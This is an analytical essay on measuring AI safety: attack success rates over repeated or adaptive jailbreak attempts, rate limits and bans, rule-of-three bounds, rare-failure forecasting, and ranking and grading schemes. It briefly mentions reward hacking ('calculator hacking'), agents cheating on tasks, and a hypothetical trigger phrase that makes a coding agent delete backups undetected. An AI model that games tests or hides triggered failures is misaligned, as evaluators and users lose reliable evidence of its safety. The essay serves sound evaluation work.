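A count of attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that one of their own sets of 100 attempts was a single attempt repeated, because neither the prompt nor the model's sampling varied. They recommend checking how many responses are distinct, though identical responses may just mean that a filter sent the same refusal each time.

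If each of n attempts has the same overall chance p of success, then F, the chance that at least one succeeds, is between p and n × p, however the attempts are related. With p = 1% and ten attempts, F is 1% if they all succeed or fail together, 9.6% if they are independent, and 10% at most. So when n × p is small, dependence can greatly reduce F but can hardly increase it. The expected number of successful attempts stays the same, so when dependence lowers F, the successes come in clusters.

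Adaptive attackers are more dangerous because p rises as they learn. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success on the first attempt, 2% on the second, and so on up to 10% on the tenth. The chance of at least one success is 43%, compared with 9.6% for an attacker who stays at 1%. A test that repeats a fixed attack ten times would miss this increase.

### Rate limits and bans

A developer can also reduce n. Rate limits cap how many attempts an account can make in a given time, which slows an attacker down but doesn't stop a patient one. A ban ends the attempts altogether. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability d, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding with one account is

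p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)]

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (p) and a 5% chance of getting the account banned (d), an attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned, compared with 63% for 100 attempts without bans. With five accounts, the chance rises to about 60% if the developer doesn't link them. An ASR@100 measured without bans can therefore overstate the risk from a casual user but be roughly right for someone willing to open new accounts. Whether an attacker does so depends partly on their budget.

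Neither measure does much to reduce accidental failures among ordinary users. A limit of 50 messages a day may never affect most of them, and a million people who send ten messages each still give the system ten million chances to fail.

### Fixing the number of attempts in advance

An evaluator who chooses N after seeing the results can make the same system look strong or weak. Opus 4.5's developer could quote 4.7% and a competitor could quote 63%, and both figures would be accurate. The designer of an attack could also choose an N at which that attack outperforms its rivals.

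*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, therefore recommends that evaluators choose their attempt budgets before testing and report the result for each. With results for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, for example, readers could see whether two curves cross and look up the result for the number of attempts that matches their own situation. The survey also recommends reporting confidence intervals and how varied the attempts were, because near-duplicates, independent variations and adaptive attacks produce different curves.

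An evaluator who stops testing a request once an attack succeeds can badly distort the single-attempt rate. Suppose a test has two requests, one that always succeeds and one that never does, and allows up to ten attempts on each. The true single-attempt rate is 50%. If the evaluator stops at the first success, the easy request uses one attempt and the hard one uses ten, so the measured rate is one success in 11 attempts, or 9%.

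## What tests with few or no failures can show

A test run with no failures can only put an upper limit on a system's failure rate, and that limit depends on the number of tests. For example, a system that fails once in 20,000 interactions would pass all 10,000 tests in a run about 61% of the time, so passing them all doesn't show that the failure rate is zero.

### The rule of three

If a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance that all m tests pass is (1 − p)ᵐ. The higher p is, the more surprising a clean run would be. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make the result less than 5% likely. The highest p they can't rule out is the solution to

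(1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives m × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/m

If a system passes m independent tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/m. This is called the *rule of three*. For example, 10,000 tests with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a day at a million interactions a day. To support a claim of at most one failure in ten million, an evaluator needs about 30 million tests with no failures.

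The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. The 95% means that evaluators who always use this method will set the bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

Claude Fable 5.1's score of 100% on single messages about self-harm on claude.ai is hard to interpret without knowing how many messages were tested. If there were 1,000, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%.

A few failures raise the bound by less than one might fear:

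| Failures in m tests | 95% upper bound | With m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/m | 0.030% |
| 1 | 4.7/m | 0.047% |
| 2 | 6.3/m | 0.063% |
| 5 | 10.5/m | 0.105% |
| 10 | 17.0/m | 0.170% |

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a company that accepts a customer-support chatbot only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures in conversations about disputed bills is below 2.5%. That takes about 120 conversations with no serious failures, or about 190 with one. The company should choose between these numbers before it starts. If it runs 120 conversations and extends the test to 190 whenever it sees exactly one failure, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 2.5% passes about 7% of the time instead of 5%.

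### Why very low rates are out of reach

Aviation engineers set a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They showed that if software has run for t hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next t hours. Showing an even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore takes a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

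In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers with one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how far driverless cars must drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule of three requires 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's taxis had driven almost exactly 275 million miles by the end of June 2026, but even without a death, those miles would not count as a single test,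 because Waymo changed the software along the way.

Language models are easier to test than aircraft because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If a test costs two cents to run and judge, 30 million tests cost $600,000, which a large developer can afford. But if each test is a long agent task that costs $5, 30 million tests cost $150 million.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the test set-up and the judge of the results then limit confidence. They also deny ever having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, although other authors often credit them with one. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can practically collect.

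### When a clean run shows less than 3/m

The rule assumes that the tests are independent draws from real use, that the judge catches every failure, and that the system stays the same. Each assumption can be wrong, often by enough to affect the result more than the number of tests does.

Tests may *leave out part of real use*. If a share w of real interactions is of a kind that the test omits, nothing rules out that all of them fail. The bound on the overall rate is then about

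3/m + w

If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate on the kind of traffic tested is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. If another 0.1% of traffic is of a kind that was never tested, all of it could fail, so the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.03% + 0.1% = 0.13%. Ten times as many tests of the same kind would only lower this to about 0.10%. Attackers can push the failure rate higher, since they look for whatever the tests left out.

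Tests may also *come in clusters*. Suppose that 10,000 prompts consist of 100 templates with 100 variants each. If the variants of a template all pass or fail together, the evaluator has really run 100 tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. When the k variants in a cluster are only partly alike, with a correlation of ρ between their results, statisticians often approximate the effective number of tests as

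m / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 10,000 tests to about 917.

If the judge misses some failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises in proportion. When a judge that catches one failure in five flags none in m tests, the result only shows that the rate is below about 15/m, which is five times the bound for a judge that catches every failure. Correcting for the judge's errors doesn't help when it has flagged nothing.

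The bound covers only the version tested. Developers who find two failures, fix them and rerun the same tests can't claim a bound of 3/m, because they have fitted the system to those tests. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault of any size, so the repaired program must run for a long time without failure before anyone can be confident in it.

### What earlier evidence can add

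Nobody tests a new model in complete ignorance. Bayesian statistics offers a way to include what people already believe, by starting from a *prior* (a distribution over possible failure rates) and updating it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini use a prior with two adjustable numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

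With a = 1, the prior has the same effect as b extra hours of testing without failures. Setting b = 0 represents complete ignorance and gives the even chance of surviving another t₀ hours.

Suppose someone wants a system to have an even chance of surviving a million hours but can test it for only 1,000. Then b has to be 999,000, which means they must believe before testing that the system has an even chance of surviving 999,000 hours. The test adds only 1,000 hours to that figure.

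The same thing happens when a developer carries evidence over from an earlier model. Suppose the old version passed a million tests without a failure, and the new one has passed 10,000. The bound depends almost entirely on how much of the old evidence still counts:

| Share of the old tests that counts | 95% upper bound for the new version |
|---|---|
| All | 3 per million |
| 10% | 27 per million |
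| None | 300 per million |

No one knows how to calculate that share. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that there was no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and there is none for language models either. A prior based on an earlier version can be badly wrong when the new version fails in a new way. ChatGPT's "calculator hacking" first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a clean record from GPT-5 would have given false confidence that GPT-5.1 wouldn't do it.

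A developer's track record adds only limited evidence that its next product will meet a target. If the last n products all met the target, and an evaluator starts with no opinion about the developer's methods, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, the next product still has about an 8% chance of missing the target.

Multiplying the failure rates of separate protections gives their combined failure rate only if they fail independently. Suppose a model complies with 1 in 1,000 harmful requests and a filter misses 1 in 1,000. The combined rate is one in a million if the failures are independent, but it is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher, if the filter misses 10% of the harmful requests the model complies with. Littlewood and Strigini report that when engineers used separately written versions of the same program, reliability improved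 much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every version.

The best prior evidence comes from restrictions that make a failure impossible. Someone who has verified that an agent cannot send email doesn't need 30 million tests to conclude that it won't email customer records to a stranger. Few of the chatbot behaviours that worry people can be prevented so simply.

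### Forecasting from near misses

A clean run treats every pass as identical, but some passes are closer to failure than others. If a model refuses a request 999 times out of 1,000, a single test will probably record a refusal and miss the danger. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast failures in a much larger set of queries. Their method works as follows:

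1. Draw a sample of queries from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. For each query, estimate the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
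5. Extend the line to S = 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries, and convert that score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the worst flood in a century. For many distributions, the highest of a large number of draws approximately follows a curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the tail then forms a straight line on this scale. In practice, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example it halves:

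| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 13.5% |

An evaluator who sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures. Yet the forecast is that 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces a failure about one time in seven.

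Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. In most of the experiments, they used a shortcut for step 2. They calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which avoided having to sample many replies.

When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true value. The paper's more detailed results, which also include smaller samples, give 72%. As a baseline, the researchers fitted a log-normal model, which draws a bell curve through all the scores instead of a line through the top ten. These are the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

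| Quantity forecast | Top-ten line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The last row is F(n | B, E, A) for n queries that each get one reply. For the riskiest query, the line's forecast was too low 34% of the time, and the log-normal's was too low 72% of the time. A developer deciding on a release should prefer the line for that reason alone, since forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones.

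An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Since 72% of forecasts fell within a factor of ten, some of the others probably missed by factors of thousands. Many of these misses involve probabilities so small that the error hardly matters in practice. A smaller experiment sampled real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In cases where the riskiest query's probability stayed below 50% in the small sample but exceeded 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

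The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Forecasting from a few thousand test queries to billions in use means extrapolating much further than anyone has checked.

### Later tests of the forecast

The method did worse on prompts from real users. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

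Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to several causes. Chance variation in the top scores tends to push the forecast up. A tail that curves instead of following a straight line can push it either way. The forecast is too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the sample misses. In their main experiment, users try to extract a password from a model, and 0.32% of the prompts are optimised attacks. A sample of 44 prompts usually contains none of them, while a set of 891 usually contains at least one.

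Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make its failures easier to forecast. In the password game, training on the forecast error reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. It also made the model much less likely to leak the password, but only because the researchers blocked updates that would have raised the risk. In a version without that protection, and with a fixed split of the prompts, the forecast improved but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. They therefore recommend checking a trained model with measurements that were not used in its training.

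Another weakness of the original method is the shortcut in step 2, because a model can give harmful help in many different words. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of any harmful reply by *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to make a less safe version, sample replies from that version, and weight each harmful reply by

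probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

Weighting the replies corrects for the altered model's greater tendency to produce harmful ones. The method matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, but it requires access to the model's parameters.

A small change in the wording of a request raised the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful reply from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Passing a test with one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass with another.

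Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen queries, with good results. But this was a fairly easy test. They split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so most of the unseen queries had close variants in the sample. The unseen set was also little more than twice the size of the sample.

### Testing where failures are likely

Importance sampling also works on inputs. If a risky kind of request makes up 1 in 10,000 conversations, an evaluator can make it half of the test and then count each failure on it as 1/5,000 of a failure. The result still estimates the failure rate in ordinary use if the 1 in 10,000 figure is right.

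Because failures tend to cluster, measuring a failure rate can take far fewer tests. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes ten million ordinary samples. They tested small models on variations of school maths problems. On one problem, 82% of a model's errors occurred when a fraction in the question was 2/7. By learning where errors were common and sampling there, the researchers needed up to 156 times fewer runs for the same precision.

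However, their search learns from failures it has already found. When a model made too few errors on a problem, Kim and colleagues left that pairing of model and problem out of their results. The method can make a rough estimate of a low failure rate much more precise, but it can't help when a test has found no failures.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by moving towards failure in stages. The method keeps the most severe results so far, searches near the prompts that caused them, and repeats. If one result in ten passes each stage, four stages reach events with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 model runs, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, built from another model's vocabulary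 so that every prompt has a known probability. They warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Deployment simulation is better for estimating that, for all but the rarest failures.

### Failures without warning signs

Every method that extrapolates from near misses assumes that the tests produce some. Suppose a coding agent works normally unless a file contains a certain phrase, in which case it deletes the customer's backups. If no test includes the phrase, the agent's probability of deleting backups may be practically zero in every test. The ten highest scores then contain no information about the danger, and the forecast risk will be low however many such tests the evaluator runs. A better forecasting formula won't fix this. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on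 rare ones, nobody can predict one from the other.

The alternative is to search for such inputs directly, for example with programs that optimise prompts until the model misbehaves. Jones and colleagues note that such a search may find failures too rare ever to occur in use, or miss real ones because it covered the wrong kind of input. In the backups example, a program that varies only the user's messages would never find the phrase, which is in a file.

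## When two safety results can be compared or combined

Evaluators who have measured two failure rates usually want to say that one system is safer or that one attack is stronger. Buyers and regulators may also want to combine many rates into a single score. Both the comparison and the combined score can be misleading even if every rate is accurate.

### Two conditions

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova and colleagues, starts from a hypothetical clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Within the trial, patients on the new treatment indisputably survived at a higher rate. Inferring that other patients would also do better requires at least a statistical test. Calling the new treatment "superior" is a further judgement that also depends on factors such as side effects and cost.

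Suppose the researchers had instead compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one. The comparison would unfairly favor the new treatment, however many patients took part, because some patients who are alive after two years die in the third.

The paper derives two conditions from this: the quantities behind the two numbers must be comparable (*conceptual coherence*), and each number must be a valid measurement of its quantity. Researchers who test language models make mistakes similar to confusing two-year with three-year survival, which no medical researcher would do. One reason for these mistakes is that very different quantities are all called "attack success rate".

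### 392 chances against one

In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues tested a new attack and an established one on the same model, Llama 2 13B. They reported attack success rates of 0.89 for the new attack and 0.31 for the old one, and concluded that the new one was more effective. But they generated 392 outputs per request for the new attack and one for the old attack, and the new attack in effect succeeded if any of its 392 outputs was harmful.

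That difference alone can produce a large gap. A request with a 1% chance of success per output has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 outputs. The new attack may still be the better one, but we can't tell from 0.89 and 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which is to give the old attack 392 chances too. The researchers could have done this because the old attack goes through 500 candidate prompts as it runs.

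They also measured how often repeated sampling succeeds without a jailbreak. They sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 160 unmodified prompts from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, using a setting that makes the model's output more random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. In the earlier comparison, the best jailbreak scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a new jailbreak adds little if it doesn't clearly outperform repeated sampling of unmodified prompts.

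The 83% doesn't show that Llama 2 is dangerous either. These prompts include harmless questions about dating apps, so the second condition fails even where the first is met.

The name of a rate is not a reliable guide to how it was calculated. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one attack achieves, and others use it for the success rate of the single best attack. If three attacks each achieve a different third of the goals, the rate is 100% under the first definition and 33% under the second.

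### A procedure for comparing results

The notation F(n | B, E, A) suggests that evaluators should first decide what the claim is about, then hold everything else fixed, including the judge. They hold all four conditions fixed when comparing two systems, and hold the system and the other three conditions fixed when studying one condition.

| What varies | Claim that can follow | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
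| System | X shows behaviour B less often than Y under these conditions | Shortening this to "X is safer" |
| Adversary A | One attack works better than another on this system | Giving one attack more attempts |
| Environment E | The system fails more often in one use than in another | Changing the system prompt as well |
| Behaviour B | The system shows one behaviour more often than another | Using harder prompts for one of them |
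| Interactions n | Risk grows by this much with exposure | Assuming the same growth for another attack |

Failure rates for different behaviours are especially easy to compare wrongly. If a model fails on 10% of prompts about crime and 5% of prompts about hate, the difference may arise because the crime prompts are more likely to cause failures. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. The rates can be compared if both sets of prompts come from real use, because they then show whether the model is more likely to fail when users ask about crime or about hate.

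To hold the adversary fixed across systems, it is often better to fix the attacker's goals, access and budget and let the attacker adapt to each system than to send every system the same text. An attack written for one system may fail on another for accidental reasons. For its security leaderboard, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to break each one reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Because only the system varied, the result supports a ranking of those four sets of safeguards against that kind of attacker in July 2026.

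Two safety results are directly comparable only if the test stayed the same. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis updated an index of how accurately different providers run the same AI models, it corrected two answer keys and changed the AI judge for one of the three component tests. It warned that scores on that test were no longer directly comparable with the old ones. The firm also scored dozens of providers' services on both versions, which is a good way to link an old test to a new one. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), the overall index moved by an average of 1.6 points between versions.

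A system can also change while keeping the same name. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) queried one commercial service twice, two months apart. Its results differed on 33.6% of the items in one benchmark, while ordinary variation would account for about 2%. Evaluators should therefore test both systems in the same period. They should also check the judge's error rates on each system, since unequal error rates can make equally safe systems appear different.

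Finally, evaluators should compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose they send the same 1,000 prompts to systems X and Y:

| | Y passes | Y fails |
|---|---|---|
| X passes | 946 | 4 |
| X fails | 18 | 32 |

X fails on 5.0% of 1,000 prompts and Y fails on 3.6% of the same prompts. If each system had been given a separate set of 1,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −0.4 to 3.2 percentage points, so chance could explain it. Because the prompts are the same, we can use McNemar's test, which ignores the 978 prompts where both systems got the same result and looks only at the other 22. X alone failed on 18 of these and Y alone failed on four. If the systems were equally likely to fail, each of the 22 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.4% of the time.

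With x prompts on which only X fails, y on which only Y fails, and m in total, the difference and its standard error are

difference = (x − y)/m

standard error ≈ √[x + y − (x − y)²/m] / m

Here the standard error is about 0.47 points, and the interval narrows to 0.5 to 2.3 points. Pairing helps because it removes the variation that comes from some prompts being hard for both systems.

The test assumes that the prompts are independent, so near-copies of one prompt should count as one. If a system's responses vary, evaluators can run each prompt several times and compare the per-prompt averages. They also need to limit how many comparisons they make. If they compare two equally safe systems on 20 hazards, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, they should expect to find about one false difference.

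The final claim should state its conditions, for example "Y gave harmful answers to fewer of these requests than X, with one attempt each and no system prompt". A different system prompt can reverse the order, as the claude.ai system prompt did for Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

### What a factor score means

Results are easy to combine when they measure the same quantity. If one laboratory finds 3 failures in 1,000 independent tests and another finds 5 in 2,000 under the same conditions, the combined result is 8 failures in 3,000 tests. Most safety scores, however, combine different quantities. One way to combine them is to look for a few underlying traits that could explain the results of many tests.

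Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this with *item response theory* (IRT), a method from educational testing that can put students on one scale even if they answered different questions. They collected results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. Their model of a single prompt is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the language model's position on the trait, b is the difficulty of the prompt, and a is its *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates models above b from models below it. A model with θ equal to b passes half the time. If a is 2, a model one unit higher passes 88% of the time and a model one unit lower passes 12% of the time.

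The researchers estimated θ for each model on each benchmark. Then they used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden variables that could produce the correlations between benchmarks. For this step they used the 134 models with complete scores. A single factor explained 47% of the variance between models, and three explained 77%:

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard |
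| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard (correlation between −0.67 and −0.77), which gives higher scores for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Truthfulness had almost no relation to refusal strictness. Some of the statistical criteria favoured two factors over three, so the firmest conclusion is that there are at least two. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes safety benchmarks as covering varied harms instead of one underlying ability.

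A factor score shows where a model stands relative to the other models tested. A score of 1 on refusal strictness means roughly one standard deviation stricter than average. It is not a unit of harm. The zero and the size of the unit depend on which models the researchers included, and doubling every θ and b while halving every a would leave all the predictions unchanged. The formula also doesn't include severity, because a prompt counts for more when it separates models well, whatever its subject. The researchers had to drop prompts on which every model got the same result, so a prompt that got weapon instructions out of all 192 models would have no effect on the scale.

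The factor names are uncertain too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they are summaries that have not necessarily been validated. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, yet it belongs to the "truthfulness" factor. Of the eight benchmarks, only AdvBench and Health-ORSC use a judge that searches for set phrases, so the "contextual harm" factor may partly reflect how that judge works. I would want to see the same factor appear with a different judge before relying on it.

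IRT is more convincing as a way to shorten tests. In *adaptive testing*, a program picks each new prompt according to the results so far. The information that a prompt provides is

a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the model's chance of passing it. A prompt with a 50% chance is about 25 times as informative as an equally discriminating one with a 99% chance. With about ten prompts chosen this way, the researchers estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than with ten random prompts. That cuts the cost of those benchmarks by 97% to 99%. The advantage shrinks as the test gets longer, and at 50 prompts random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

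A developer could use a ten-prompt test to check every version of a model during training. But the test only predicts the score on the full benchmark, so any flaw in the benchmark also affects the test. It also can't show that a failure is rare.

The same study shows how averaging benchmarks can go wrong. When the researchers averaged all eight, OR-Bench-Hard partly cancelled out the refusal tests, and 25 random prompts reproduced the models' ranking on that average rather poorly (a correlation of 0.65). Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging raised the correlation to 0.82. The new average is more coherent statistically, but it gives models credit for refusing harmless requests, which few users want.

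### Grades relative to a reference

AILuminate, a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, gives chatbots a grade instead of a percentage. It covers 12 hazards, from violent crime to bad financial advice, with one prompt and one response at a time. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, define the grades by dividing a system's rate of unsafe responses by that of a reference system:

| Grade | Rate of unsafe responses |
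|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more |

MLCommons sets the reference using the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. It takes the higher of their two rates of unsafe responses, so at least two such systems always get a "Good" or better. This bases the reference on what developers have shown to be achievable, so MLCommons doesn't have to decide what percentage of unsafe responses is acceptable.

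As a result, a system's grade can change while the system stays the same. If the reference rate is 2%, a system with 1.6% unsafe responses is "Good". If better small models bring the reference down to 1%, the same system becomes "Fair". Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve and regard this as a way to raise standards over time. But a buyer who compares grades from different years could easily misread them, because only "Excellent" has a fixed meaning.

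The judge's mistakes also affect the grades. MLCommons designed its judge to miss few unsafe responses, accepting many false alarms in return. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this bias affects grades much less because the reference system's score has it too. But dividing one inflated rate by another doesn't fully remove the inflation. Suppose a system's true rate is 1% and the reference's is 2%, so the system should be graded "Very Good". If the judge catches every unsafe response but also flags 3% of the safe ones, the observed rates are about 4% and 5%. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the grade falls to "Good". Such false alarms push every system towards the middle grade. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a result's margin of error can span several grades.

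All unsafe responses count equally toward the overall grade, whatever the hazard. If the 12 hazards had equal numbers of prompts, a system that failed on 6% of the weapons prompts and nothing else would have an overall rate of 0.5%. If the overall reference rate were 1%, the system would be graded "Very Good". A reader would have to check the separate grade for weapons to see the problem.

A high grade also applies only to the kind of user the benchmark simulates. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes this user as naive or moderately knowledgeable, and warns that a good result only means the test found no critical weakness. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models received "Good" or "Very Good" grades under standard use, but safety performance fell for every model tested with adversarial prompts.

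### How weights reverse a ranking

On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that combines five tests of how well models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. According to *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the score is an average that gives refusals more weight because the index covers only very serious harms.

"More weight" leaves a lot open. In this invented example, model X refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model Y refuses 92% and answers 95%:

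| Weight on refusing harmful requests | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| 2/3 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| 3/4 | 93.5 | 92.8 |

Weights of two-thirds and three-quarters both favour refusals, but Y ranks above X at two-thirds and below X at three-quarters. The order changes at a weight of about 0.71.

A weight of 0.71 is easier to judge when converted into counts of harmful answers and refusals. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful. Over 100,000 requests, X would help with two harmful ones and Y with eight, but X would also refuse about 15,000 more harmless ones. Someone who prefers X is therefore willing to accept about 2,500 unnecessary refusals for each harmful answer prevented. That may be reasonable if the harmful requests are about weapons, but absurd if they are for insults.

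Weights can also change between versions of an index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Decision Index, which isn't about safety, it cut the weight of one test from 25% to 10%. Such a change can raise or lower a model's score even if its behavior stays the same.

The Safety Index also tests closed and open-weight models in different set-ups. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker could do the same. This is a sensible way to compare what such an attacker would face, but a bank can't use the results to judge which model would be safer behind the bank's own filters.

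### One score or a profile

The best argument for a single score is that many decisions are yes or no. Ghosh and colleagues want a top-level grade for people without technical training who are deciding whether to buy, release or permit a system. Given a table of 12 rates, these readers will combine them anyway, probably by giving most weight to whichever one they noticed first. If the formula for a single score is published, others can at least check and dispute the weights. A single score is also easier for newspapers to report, and a bad one can more easily embarrass the developer.

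The argument for reporting a profile of separate results is that users have different needs. A children's tutoring service and a chemical supplier have little reason to weight those results the same way. A single score can also hide trade-offs. Stanford HAI reports that in recent studies, training to improve one quality, such as safety, privacy or fairness, consistently made others worse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting abilities separately where benchmarks measure different things, and justifying the weights in any combined score.

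Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes profiles. These results are for three models released in November 2026, and lower is better:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The first two columns give the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds, and the third gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, so adding them up would mix attempts with runs. But Astra has the lowest rate in every column and Neon has the highest, so, as with Waymo's crash rates, the choice of weights can't change the ranking on these tests. This assumes the differences are larger than the margins of error.

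When the columns rank the systems differently, a buyer can set a limit for each hazard and reject any system that exceeds any of them. A limit of 3% on both kinds of misuse, for example, would leave only Astra. Unlike a weighted average, this rule doesn't let a low rate of cheating make up for a high rate of help with chemical weapons. The buyer still has to choose the limits, and a system can be rejected for missing one by a tenth of a percentage point, so limits work best when they are set before the buyer sees the results.

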